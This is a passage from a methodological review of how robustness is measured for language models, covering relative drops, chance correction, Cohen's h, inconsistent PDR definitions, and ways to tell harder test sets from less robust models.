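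Relative drops alone can mislead readers about which model is more robust. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to prompt wording reduced accuracy by 22.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and by 10.0% for LLaMA-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. The 10.0% drop wasn't statistically significant, and the smaller model may have had little accuracy to lose.

*CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, deals with this by including the shifted score in its robustness measure alongside the ratio s / b. That penalises weak models, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because a low value can come from a large drop or a low score. Printing the shifted score next to the drop seems simpler.

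### The score from guessing

On ANLI, the fine-tuned NLI model lost about 95% of its lead over guessing, which shrank from 56.1 points to 2.9. Its relative drop was 59.5%, which could be misread as meaning that a good part of its skill survived. Even falling all the way to guessing would have given a relative drop of only 62.7%.

This ceiling varies between tasks. With two equally common labels instead of three, a model that started at 89.40 would fall to chance level after a relative drop of 44.1%. In NER, where guessing scores almost zero, the ceiling is close to 100%. A relative drop of 40% can therefore mean near-total failure in one task and moderate damage in another.

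The largest relative drop a model can show before it reaches chance is also smaller for weak models, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on a three-way task, where guessing scores about 33%, model A's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and model B's from 45% to 36%. The relative drops are 33% and 20%, so B looks more robust. But B has lost 77% of its lead over guessing, while A has lost 53%.

Chance correction fixes this by rescaling each score:

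corrected score = (score − c) / (1 − c)

Guessing now scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. If c is the same for both test sets, the relative drop in corrected scores is (b − s) / (b − c), the formula in the first table. If c differs, the researcher has to correct each score with the c for its test set before comparing them.

*MuseBench* (2026) applies the correction to each question, because its questions have different numbers of options. A right answer always earns 1. A wrong answer to a question with K options earns −1 / (K − 1), which is −1 for two options and −1/3 for four.

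Choosing c is difficult. On ContractNLI, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 50.82. If c is 33.33, the score expected from guessing, the corrected score is 0.26. If c is 46.29, which a model can probably get by always giving the same answer, the corrected score is 0.08. The fine-tuned model's score of 37.06 is above the first value of c but below the second.

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which it calculates from how often each rater uses each label. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specificComments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that kappa equals chance-corrected accuracy if one treats the human annotator's labels as the truth.

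Suppose half the items in a test set are entailments and a model answers "entailment" every time, scoring 50%. With c at one third, its corrected score is 0.25, which suggests some skill. But the expected agreement is 50%, so its kappa is 0. *None of the Others* also reports "Cohen's kappa" but sets c to one divided by the number of options, so the two papers use the same name for different corrections.

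Chance correction is also unstable for models that barely beat guessing to begin with. T5-3B, without training for the task, scored 35.44 on MNLI and 33.53 on ANLI. It lost 91% of its lead over guessing, but that lead was only 2.1 points.

### Counting right answers or errors

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 99% to 98% and another's from 60% to 58%. The relative drops are 1.0% and 3.3%, so the first model looks more robust. But its errors have doubled, from 1 per hundred to 2, while the second model's errors have grown by 5%, from 40 to 42. By the error ratio, the second model is more robust.

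The ranking in the *Too Big to Fool* example also reverses when we compare errors instead of accuracy. Model A's errors rise from 20 to 25 per hundred, an increase of 25%, while model B's rise from 40 to 45, an increase of 12.5%. A therefore has the larger relative increase in errors, even though B has the larger relative drop in accuracy.

*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) uses relative changes in errors, on the grounds that this removes dependence on a model's baseline accuracy. *Robust Onion* divides by accuracy instead, for much the same reason. The two methods can rank the same models in opposite orders, so this justification can't be right for both in general.

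Medical researchers have a similar problem, because they can measure a treatment's effect on the number of deaths or on the number of survivors. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, describes a solution that the biostatistician Mindel Sheps published in 1958. For a harmful factor such as smoking, she divided the extra deaths by the number of people who would have survived without it, because they are the only ones it can kill. If smoking never saves anyone, the result is the share of would-be survivors it kills. The entomologist W. S. Abbott had proposed an equivalent formula for insect sprays in 1925.

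This is an argument for using the relative drop with language models, because a typo can make an answer wrong only if it would otherwise have been right. If typos never turn a wrong answer into a right one, the relative drop is the share of right answers that they make wrong.

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which takes its title from Sheps's paper, explains when such a ratio stays the same across settings. In the simplest case, vulnerability to the harm must be unrelated to the baseline risk. For example, if typos broke 10% of right answers whatever the model's ability, scores of 90 and 50 would fall to 81 and 45, which is the same relative drop. A constant percentage seems unlikely for language models, because a lucky guess is probably easier to break than an answer the model reliably gets right.

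The other assumption, that no wrong answer becomes right, often fails too. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and adding typos makes 20 of those answers wrong but 10 of the wrong answers right. The score falls to 60, a relative drop of 14%, although 29% of the right answers became wrong. The interpretation doesn't apply at all to the BOSS scores, because the tweets in SemEval aren't altered Amazon reviews, so there are no pairs of answers to compare.

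Log-odds and Cohen's h can be computed from either right answers or errors, because swapping them only changes the sign of the difference. In the first example, the log-odds change by −0.70 for the model that falls from 99 to 98 and by −0.08 for the other, so the first model has the larger drop, as it does with the error ratio. A user who cares about the total number of new mistakes might still prefer the first model, because it makes one more mistake per hundred and the other makes two more.

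### Gains, and scores near zero

The relative drop gives very different sizes to a fall and a rise between the same two scores. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fall from 0.8 to 0.1, which is a relative drop of 0.875. A rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a relative drop of −7. Cohen's h is −1.57 for the fall and 1.57 for the rise.

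The BOSS results include almost exactly this case. Yuan and colleagues tested T0-3B on toxicity detection without training it for the task. It scored 10.60 on the baseline set, Civil Comments, and 80.92 on AdvCivil, which is a relative drop of −663%. A fall from 80.92 to 10.60 would be a relative drop of only 87%, so in an average over models, one such rise would cancel out more than seven such falls.

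T0-3B probably wasn't any better at recognising toxicity in AdvCivil. T5-3B's score made a similar jump, from 21.03 to 75.94, so both models probably labelled most comments toxic and scored higher because AdvCivil contains a larger share of toxic comments. Cohen's h wouldn't reveal this either.

Very low baselines also make the relative drop erratic. LLaMA-7B, an early open model, had an F1 of 0.49 out of 100 on Few-NERD and averaged 0.15 on the shifted sets, a relative drop of 69%. With worked examples in the prompt, it still couldn't do the task, scoring 0.63 on Few-NERD and averaging 0.56 on the shifted sets, but its relative drop was only 12%. T5-3B scored 0 on all four NER sets, so its relative drop is 0/0, which is undefined.

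*PromptRobust* has a more extreme example, from tests of altered prompts built to fool one model and then tried on others. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna the prompts that one attack had produced against T5-large, the average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. They interpret negative averages like this as unexpected improvements.

However, PDR can't be higher than 1, so a standard deviation that large requires at least one value below −7. A value that low means the score rose at least eightfold, from a baseline of less than 13%. Vicuna's main results cover only classification tasks on which guessing would earn 25% or more. Most likely, Vicuna rarely gave a usable answer to the original prompt, so its score could easily rise by chance.

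Calculating PDR separately for each question causes another problem. The answer to the original question scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If it is wrong but the model answers some altered versions correctly, the PDR is undefined, and researchers leave the question out of the average.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and an alteration makes 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 50%, so the PDR for the whole dataset is 0. The average of the per-question PDRs leaves out the 10 corrected answers and counts 10 drops of 100% among the remaining 90 questions, which gives 11%. With right-or-wrong scoring, this average can never be negative, even when the alteration improves accuracy.

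### Cohen's h in practice

Ackerman and colleagues proposed Cohen's h for tests of everyday variation in wording, which can help a model as well as harm it. They used three datasets:

- PopQA, with 14,200 factual questions about people, books, countries and so on.
- BoolQ, with 3,200 yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- SIGA, with 2,100 short statements that a model has to classify as abusive towards a social group or not.

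They added paraphrases and versions with typos or different capitalisation or spacing. For BoolQ, they also added versions with an unrelated passage. This increased the datasets to 204,200, 29,300 and 20,800 items. They tested seven open models, the largest being Llama3-Instruct with 70 billion parameters.

For each question, they calculated h from the score on the original version and the share of altered versions that the model got right. They divided h by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, then averaged it over the questions. The averages were between −0.07 and 0.00. When they averaged the absolute values instead, the results were between 0.04 and 0.18.

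Mixtral, for example, scored 39% on the original PopQA questions and 36% on the altered ones. Many answers changed, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out, so its signed effect was −0.04 while its absolute effect was 0.16. By the usual rules of thumb, an effect on this scale is "small" from about 0.064 and "medium" from about 0.159. Only one of the 21 signed averages reached the "small" threshold, while most of the absolute averages did.

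The absolute effect is zero only if no score changes, so the finding that nearly all the absolute effects were significantly different from zero is weak evidence that the models are fragile.

The two versions of the measure can also lead to different conclusions. Ackerman and colleagues write that paraphrases harmed Llama3-Instruct more than superficial changes did on all three datasets. On PopQA, however, its accuracy fell further with superficial changes (from 37% to 32%) than with paraphrases (from 37% to 34%). Only the absolute effect was larger for paraphrases (0.15 against 0.12).

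Models with low accuracy can still look robust. Flan-T5-XXL scored 13% on both the original and the altered PopQA questions, so its signed effect was 0.00. Llama3-Instruct's effect was −0.04, but it got 33% of the altered questions right.

Another drawback of h is that it stretches the ends of the scale. According to Ackerman and colleagues, a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 has the same h as a fall from 0.8 to about 0.36. That makes sense for detecting differences between samples, but it has an odd effect on averages over questions. If a model gets the original right and fails one of five altered versions, the question contributes 0.295. Five such questions contribute 1.48, while one question on which the model fails all five versions contributes 1, even though there are five failures in both cases.

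The researchers mention other limits. The measure suits right-or-wrong scoring, and other measures might be better for continuous scores. They tested only a few open models on three datasets, and their automatic paraphrases stayed close to the original wording. They also report a correlation of about 0.995 between h and PDR when the original answer is right, but the correlation follows from the formulas, so it isn't independent evidence for either measure.

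### One name for several formulas

Papers that report "PDR" don't always calculate it the same way. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning* (2024) and *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) follow *PromptRobust* and calculate it over a whole dataset, dividing one total by another. Because the formula uses totals rather than averages, both versions of the dataset need the same number of items. Ackerman and colleagues cite the same source for PDR but calculate it for each question.

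In Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, the appendix also credits Zhu and colleagues, but the printed formula has the fraction upside down:

1 − (original score / altered score)

With this formula, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 gives −1, and a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 gives 0.5. For a single right-or-wrong answer, the formula is undefined whenever the altered version's answer is wrong, and it equals 1 when the original answer is wrong and the altered version's answer is right.

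This may be a misprint, and it may not have affected the results. In their main analysis, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treated each version of a prompt in turn as the original and averaged the results. If they did the same for PDR, each pair of versions appears in both orders, so inverting the fraction doesn't change the average, apart from divisions by zero. PDR is only a secondary measure in their paper.

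Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, calculate PDR from ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a generated summary's wording matches a reference summary. They report the absolute value, so a gain looks the same as a drop. For their own method on one set of news summaries, the values are 0.0006 for typos, 0.0015 for synonyms and 0.0057 for paraphrases.

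The mean of those three is 0.0026, but the table gives 0.0012, which would be correct if the paraphrase value had the opposite sign to the other two and partly cancelled them out. Li and colleagues use this lower figure to report an 81% reduction compared with a rival method, SMART, but averaging the printed values for both methods gives a reduction of about 60%. Li and colleagues also warn that a high PDR on medical summaries may partly reflect valid rewording, because ROUGE-L falls when a summary makes the same point in different words.

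The percent sign also causes confusion. *Robustness in Large Language Models* defines accuracy drop as a difference that may be "absolute or percentage", so a "20% drop" from 80 could end at 60 or at 64. Romanou and colleagues report drops in percentage points but label them with a percent sign. Their largest average drop for any group of changes is 21.61 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with extra characters added around the prompt. For a model with a baseline score of 60, losing that many points would be a relative drop of 36%.

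### When the relative drop is fair, and where the alternatives fail

If two models have the same baseline score on the same test, all seven measures rank them in the same order, because only the shifted score differs. The relative drop works well when baselines are close. With baselines of 90 and 88, it ranks the models differently from the absolute drop only if the two absolute drops are within about 2% of each other. It is familiar and has no units. For perturbations, it also has Sheps's interpretation as long as few wrong answers become right. It is a reasonable choice for comparing similar models on altered versions of one dataset.

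The shifted score is the best guide for a user whose data resemble the shifted set, but it is lower on harder tests and higher for models that are better at the task in general. Effective robustness is meant to remove the effect of general ability by comparing a model with others that have the same baseline score.

The absolute drop is easy to understand, but it can't be larger than the baseline score, and a 10-point drop in F1 isn't equivalent to a 10-point drop in three-way accuracy.

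The error ratio exaggerates tiny changes in very good models. A fall from 99.9 to 99.5 multiplies the errors by five, although it adds only four errors per thousand items. The ratio is undefined if the baseline is perfect. For weak models, it understates large drops. A model with a baseline of 60 makes 40 errors per hundred items, so its ratio can't exceed 2.5 even if it fails every item.

Log-odds are infinite at accuracies of 0 and 100% and very sensitive near them. On a 200-item test, going from 199 right answers to 198 roughly halves a model's odds. Few readers can picture what a change of −0.7 in log-odds means, and the measure doesn't correct for guessing.

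A paper can avoid much of this by reporting the baseline score, the shifted score and the score from guessing alongside whichever measure it uses. Readers can calculate all seven measures from those three scores, but they can't recover the scores from a relative drop alone.

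## Telling a harder test from a less robust model

Most of these measures compare scores from two test sets, and one set may be harder than the other. This matters less for typos and similar perturbations, because the altered items are copies of the originals. With data from another source, a large drop in score can mean that the model performs poorly on unfamiliar text, or that the new items are harder for any model.

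Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) faced this problem when they built new test sets for two image benchmarks, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, and they suggested that the models couldn't generalise to slightly "harder" images. The drops could be due to the images as much as to the models.

One way to tell a harder test from a less robust model is to see how a model trained on the new data scores. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, illustrates this with photos of wheat. Suppose a model learns to find heads of wheat in European fields and then does worse in North America. If the wheat there is harder to detect because it grows more densely, a model trained on North American photos would also score lower there than the first model does in Europe. Comparing the first model's scores in the two regions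 would therefore exaggerate the effect of the shift.

Researchers in language processing have made similar comparisons for longer. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (2012) reports a "transfer loss" for classifiers of Amazon reviews, which is the error of a classifier adapted from other data minus the error of a simple classifier trained on the target data.

### Source drop and target drop

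The fullest treatment for language models comes from Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*. A domain here is a body of text with a common topic, style or source, such as book reviews. They use three scores for each shift from a source domain to a target domain:

- SS, the source in-domain score, comes from training and testing on the source.
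- TT, the target in-domain score, comes from training and testing on the target.
- ST, the cross-domain score, comes from training on the source and testing on the target.

Each pair of scores gives a difference:

- Source drop: SD = SS − ST
- Target drop: TD = TT − ST
- In-domain difference: IDD = SS − TT

The source drop is the usual absolute drop. Adding and subtracting TT splits it into two parts:

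SD = SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT) = TD + IDD

The in-domain difference doesn't involve the cross-domain score at all, so Calderon and colleagues treat it as a sign of how much harder the target is. (Their appendix also prints TD = IDD − SD, which has the sign the wrong way round.)

They illustrate this with three imaginary domains. A model trained on A scores 90 on A but only 75 on B and 75 on C, so it looks equally fragile on both. But a model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C. On B, the first model is 5 points short of what training on B would achieve. On C, it is 5 points better than a model trained for the purpose. If the model trained on C also scores 85 on both A and B, the example covers all four combinations of signs:

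| Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Classic |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 | Observed |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 | −20 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 | −10 | No Challenge |

In the Unobserved scenario, the score rises after the shift, but it is still 5 points below what the model would score if trained on A. A tester who looked only at the source drop would miss this problem.

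A negative target drop may seem odd, because training on the target should help. Calderon and colleagues explain it with maths problems. In the Observed scenario, a model trained on elementary problems may solve the few warm-up questions in a graduate-level set, while a model trained only on graduate problems doesn't learn even the basics because the problems are too hard. In the No Challenge scenario, the training and test sets are swapped, and a model that has mastered graduate problems should do well on elementary ones. Noise can also produce any of the four scenarios.

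### Why the average drops are equal, and when they aren't

If every domain serves as both source and target, the average source drop equals the average target drop. With n domains, each in-domain score appears n − 1 times as SS and n − 1 times as TT, so the in-domain differences cancel out and only the cross-domain scores matter.

A second example in the appendix covers all six shifts between A, B and C. The in-domain scores and the shifts from A are the same as before, but the model trained on C now scores 80 on A and 75 on B. The source drops are 15, 15, −15, 15, −10 and −5, and the target drops are 5, −5, −5, 5, 10 and 5. Both sets of drops average 2.5. Over only the three shifts to a harder domain, the average source drop is 15 and the average target drop is 1.7.

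Like those three shifts, a challenge set is used only as a target, so the in-domain difference is part of every source drop and nothing cancels it. In the BOSS table, the fine-tuned NLI model had a source drop of 53.2 points from MNLI to ANLI, where it scored 36.19. If the same model would score 55 on ANLI after training on it, the target drop would be about 19 points and the other 34 would reflect a harder test. Averaging over BOSS's three shifted NLI sets doesn't remove this difference, since Yuan and colleagues picked hard sets on purpose.

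### The experiments

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark in which every domain has enough labelled data to train on. It covers seven tasks with five or six domains each. The NLI domains are five genres of MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations, and the question-answering domains are six Wikipedia topics. Within a task, every domain has the same amount of training data, and the classification tasks also have balanced labels.

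They fine-tuned 12 smaller models and prompted nine large language models, including GPT-4. The prompted models received a few worked examples from the source domain, usually four, so the domain shift was between the examples in the prompt and the test item. To limit costs, these tests used three domains and 600 test items per task.

With 21 models and various settings, this came to more than 14,000 shifts. But the seven tasks have only 180 ordered pairs of domains in total, so most of the shifts repeat the same pairs with another model or setting.

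The table shows results for one large fine-tuned model per task. The first four tasks use RoBERTa-Large and are scored with F1. The others use T5-Large and are scored with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text. The last two columns give the share of the variance in each drop that the in-domain difference explains, averaged over the fine-tuned models.

| Task | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop | Variance in source drop explained | Variance in target drop explained |
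|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 2.97 | 13.92 | 19.82 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| NLI | 1.48 | 4.83 | 2.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 23.90 | 35.28 | 32.41 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Question answering | 0.29 | 6.01 | 2.53 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Question generation | 0.13 | 4.26 | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Summarisation | 0.98 | 4.62 | 2.55 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Title generation | 1.26 | 6.78 | 5.06 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

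In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the model has to find each feature that a text comments on, such as a laptop's battery, and label the opinion of it. DeBERTa-Large also lost 21.8 points on average on this task. The drop is probably so large because people mention different features in restaurant and laptop reviews.

An average drop near zero can hide harder shifts. In question answering, RoBERTa-Large lost 0.29 points on average but 6.01 in the worst case. In sentiment analysis, its worst target drop was about 6 points larger than its worst source drop, so the usual comparison, which uses the source drop, would have made at least one serious failure look milder.

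Prompted models show most clearly why the reference point matters. On the same three domains of aspect-based sentiment, GPT-3.5 and the best fine-tuned model were about equally fragile when measured by their worst source drops, which were 37.0 and 35.3 points. But GPT-3.5's worst target drop was 2.4 points, compared with 32.4 for the fine-tuned model. At least 34.6 points of GPT-3.5's worst source drop therefore came from the in-domain difference.

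The Classic scenario was the most common for fine-tuned models, with a share above 50% in most tasks, while all four scenarios were common for prompted models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that new domains generally harm model performance less than challenge sets suggest.

Their own shifts are mild by design, though, because most of the domains within a task come from the same dataset or website and share annotation rules. Scores can fall much further when the test data comes from outside Wikipedia than when only the Wikipedia topic changes. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) found average drops of 14.0 points on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, although many of the models they tested were older and weaker. So the Calderon results show that a change of topic often lowers performance only slightly, but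 not that drops on other kinds of data are mostly exaggerated.

### How much of the pattern is arithmetic

For fine-tuned NLI models, the in-domain difference explains 83% of the variance in the source drop but only 6% of the variance in the target drop. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that a large source drop usually reflects a harder domain.

Part of the 83% arises because source drop (SS − ST) and in-domain difference (SS − TT) both contain SS, so a higher source score raises both. Even if the three scores were independent and had equal variance, the in-domain difference would explain 25% of the variance in the source drop.

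But it would explain 25% of the variance in the target drop too, because those two share TT. Shared terms alone can't produce the gap between 83% and 6%. The gap arises because cross-domain scores follow the target's in-domain score (a correlation of 0.82 in fine-tuned NLI) more closely than the source's (−0.28). A test domain that is hard for models trained on it tends to be hard for models trained on other domains too.

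A theorem in the appendix makes the connection exact. Let x be the variance of the in-domain scores, and let y be the covariance of ST with TT minus its covariance with SS. If source and target are independent draws, then:

- Cov(IDD, SD) = x + y
- Cov(IDD, TD) = −x + y

The x comes from the shared terms and y is the empirical finding. A positive y also makes the source drop vary more than the target drop. The greater variance of the source drop, its stronger link to the in-domain difference and the resemblance between cross-domain and target scores are therefore one finding in three forms. (The theorem adds that the source drop is also larger in average absolute size, but the proof compares squared drops, which doesn't establish this.)

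Calderon and colleagues also compared the drops with the difference in word frequencies between domains, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In fine-tuned sentiment analysis, this divergence correlated at 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop. The target drop had the higher correlation in all seven fine-tuned tasks, which looks like independent evidence that it measures the shift better.

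However, it isn't very independent. The divergence from A to C is the same as from C to A, while the in-domain difference changes sign, so the two are uncorrelated over all pairs. Adding the in-domain difference to the target drop therefore mostly adds noise. The target drop would usually have the higher correlation simply because it varies less.

The 83% also describes variation between shifts, not the share of any particular drop that difficulty accounts for. If every model scored exactly 20 points below a target-trained one, the in-domain difference would explain all the variance in the source drop, even though every shift would still have harmed performance.

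### What the target drop depends on

The target drop is most useful to a team deciding whether to label data from a new domain, because it estimates how much the score would improve with training on that data. A team that can't get labels has to accept the shifted score, whatever caused the drop.

Measuring the target drop requires a lot of labelled target data, because the target-trained model needs as many training examples as the source-trained one for a fair comparison. A smaller target training set would lower TT and shrink the target drop, making the source-trained model look more robust than it is. *WILDS* rejects this comparison for all ten of its datasets because the target data are too scarce.

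A low TT can also come from bad labels. Suppose that, scored against correct labels, a source-trained model gets 90 on the source and 80 on the target of a two-way task, while a target-trained model gets 90 on the target. The source and target drops are both 10, and the domains are equally hard. If 20% of the target's test labels are wrong at random, the scores on the target become 68 and 74. The source drop rises to 22, the target drop falls to 6, and the target appears 16 points harder than the source. Wrong labels in the target's training data would lower TT further.

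A high TT can be misleading too. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) studied an NLI challenge set meant to test reasoning about numbers. One model closed the whole performance gap after further training on 100 examples, probably too few for it to have learned to reason about numbers. In this set, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labelled "neutral". Three simple rules score over 80%. Using a target-trained model as the reference would therefore penalise the source-trained model for not having learned these quirks.

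Differences in labelling conventions, such as those between Few-NERD and CoNLL, have a similar effect. The target drop counts them as a failure of robustness, even if the source-trained tagger handled the text just as well.

The mix of labels also affects measured robustness. In their main question-answering experiment, Calderon and colleagues kept the share of unanswerable questions at 20% in every domain. When they let it vary between 5% and 40%, RoBERTa-Base's worst target drop rose from 5.0 points to 24.4, while its average drop hardly changed (0.86 to 0.71).

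A model that learns little from target data also has a small target drop. In the aspect-based sentiment tests, GPT-3.5 averaged 52.7 with examples from the target domain and 51.9 with examples from another domain. The best fine-tuned model averaged 74.4 and 47.2. GPT-3.5 is better across domains, but its tiny target drop partly reflects how little it gained from target-domain examples.

The measure doesn't work for zero-shot models. Gpt-3.5-turbo received no training or worked examples for the BOSS tasks, so it has no source domain in this sense. ST and TT would be the same run of the same model, so the target drop would be zero by definition. Its entire 19.9-point average drop in NLI would count as in-domain difference, even if the model had seen less contract text than ordinary English. Its pretraining data must contain more of some kinds of text than others, but nobody can retrain it on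 contracts alone to measure the effect.

### Using a small amount of target data

If there is too little labelled target data for a full training set, *WILDS* recommends training on a mixture of source and target data and testing on the target. In the wheat example, the mixed model scored 63.3 on the target photos and the ordinary model scored 49.6. Both models were tested on target photos, so harder photos can't explain the 13.7-point gap. The method assumes that one model can fit both domains well. If it can't, the mixed model will score too low and the gap will be too small.

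Liu and colleagues' method needs even less data. They take a model trained on the original dataset, train it further on a few challenge examples, and test it on both sets. If the gap between the two scores closes and the score on the original set doesn't drop, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model itself probably can't handle the challenge examples.

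They tried this on altered MNLI items. One set added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which doesn't change the answer. ESIM, an older NLI model, closed over 90% of the gap after training on 100 examples. With misspelled items, further training helped little. If the original score falls, as it did with the number problems, the two datasets may conflict or the model may have learned a quirk. The labels also need to be fairly balanced, or the model can just learn to give the most common answer.

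### Human scores

Human performance can serve as a reference point without the need for a model trained on the target data. Miller and colleagues built new test sets for SQuAD from New York Times, Reddit and Amazon review passages, keeping the rest of the procedure nearly identical. Some of the researchers practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set.

| New source | Average drop for models (F1) | Average drop for people (F1) |
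|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

If the Amazon questions were simply ambiguous or badly labelled, people should have lost more than 3 points. Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new sets differed in answer types, the reasoning required, or how much the question's grammar differed from the passage's, but none of these explained much of the drop.

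Subtracting the human drop from the model drop leaves about 14 points for Amazon. This works only if people and models find the same things hard, which isn't always true. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic, median model accuracy was 58% on questions that people rated easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Human scores near 95 may also be too close to the maximum to show much difference in difficulty. People have also read all kinds of text, so their scores show what is possible with broad experience, not what a model could learn from SQuAD.

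The human baseline also depends on who takes the test. The researchers did much better on SQuAD than the crowdworkers in the original human baseline. A team that used untrained annotators could mistake the annotators' unfamiliarity with the task for a difficult test.

### A strong reference model

Human scores are expensive, so a tester may use another model's drop to estimate the difference in difficulty. The BOSS table allows a rough attempt, with gpt-3.5-turbo as the reference:

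| Shift | Drop for fine-tuned model | Drop for gpt-3.5-turbo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to DynaSent | 43.6 | 11.2 | 32.4 |
| MNLI to ANLI | 53.2 | 21.9 | 31.3 |
| Few-NERD to CoNLL | 10.8 | −14.8 | 25.6 |

By this estimate, difficulty accounts for about a quarter of the drop on DynaSent and two fifths of the drop on ANLI. CoNLL looks easier than Few-NERD, so the fine-tuned tagger's modest drop would understate its lack of robustness.

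I wouldn't rely on these numbers much, particularly for NER.

Gpt-3.5-turbo scored only 36.53 on Few-NERD, perhaps because it had to guess the dataset's labelling rules from a list of eight types. It is unsafe here to assume, as the method does, either that the reference model is equally suited to both test sets or that a one-point difference in score means the same at different levels of skill.

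A stronger model can at least show what score is possible. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% over the three rounds of ANLI, while the fine-tuned model scored 36.19%. Bad labels therefore can't be the main reason for the fine-tuned model's low score, unless Grok had memorised them. If the stronger model also does badly, the result is harder to interpret, because that model may have the same weakness as the others.

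### Items of matched difficulty

Another option is to compare items that are equally hard. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measures an item's difficulty by the share of other models that answer it correctly. This share averaged 62% on its English items and 48% on its items in Indian languages, so the study groups items by difficulty before comparing the two sets. It still doesn't attribute the remaining gap to language, because the sets may differ in subject and translation quality. The models also agreed only moderately on which items were hard, with correlations of 0.40–0.52.

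Item response theory, a method from educational testing, also takes into account how able the models are that fail an item. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use a simple version:

P(model j solves item i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − b_i))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. For most benchmarks, Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulties from 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, using up to 32 attempts per item. They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, so 0.6 on one benchmark may not mean the same difficulty as 0.6 on another. A robustness tester would have to fit both test sets together to put their difficulties on the same scale.

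*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) adds a second number for each item, measuring how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. This can reduce the influence of mislabelled items, since strong models may fail them as often as weak ones do.

Both methods are circular. Suppose all the reference models do badly on tweets because they learned mainly from edited text. The tweets will then get high difficulty values, and a new model with the same weakness will show no drop on them compared with other items rated equally difficult. The comparison can show that a model is less robust than the reference models, but a weakness it shares with them will look like a property of the test.

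Testers can partly separate the difficulty of a challenge set from a model's weakness by also testing the model on ordinary items from the same pool. *M-GATE* (2026) asks models to detect grammatical errors and favours items that fooled a panel of models. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the ordinary items, they scored 0.89 and 0.94. The low scores therefore come from selecting hard items, and both models detect typical errors well.

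Test writers can also match difficulty in advance. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of new maths problems whose writers aimed for the same distribution of solution steps as in GSM8K. The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, so a small drop shared by all models could still mean that the new problems are harder. Large differences in the drop between models are more informative. Llama-2-70B fell from 53.8 on GSM8K to 51.6 on GSM1k, while Xwin-Math-7B fell from 52.9 to 42.8. The two models had nearly the same score on GSM8K, so harder problems alone are unlikely to explain why one lost 2.2 points and the other 10.1.

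### Changed texts and changed answers

A drop can also come from new kinds of text, from different right answers for the same kind of text, or from both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates these two changes without training a model on the target domain. It takes texts that could plausibly come from either domain and compares the model's expected error under each domain's labels. If the error is higher under the target's labels, the relation between text and label has changed. The rest of the drop comes from texts that are more common in one domain than in the other.

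This could help with the labelling problems in BOSS. If short, factual sentences count as neutral in SemEval but not in Amazon, the difference should appear on sentences common to both. The method still needs enough overlap between the datasets, and labelled target items to estimate the errors. ContractNLI premises are so much longer than MNLI premises that there may be hardly any shared texts to compare.

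## Separating robustness from general ability

Llama-2-70B and Xwin-Math-7B were easy to compare on GSM1k because they had nearly the same score on GSM8K. Most models don't have such a close match. A better model usually scores higher on shifted data too, since much of what it has learned helps on both the original and the shifted test sets. If a new model beats an old one by 5 points on tweets, it may cope better with unfamiliar text, or it may just be better at sentiment analysis.

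The target drop compares a model's score on the new data with that of a model trained on that data. Effective robustness compares the model's score with the score expected from other models with the same baseline score. Effective robustness requires no training on the new data, but it needs results for many other models.

### Effective robustness

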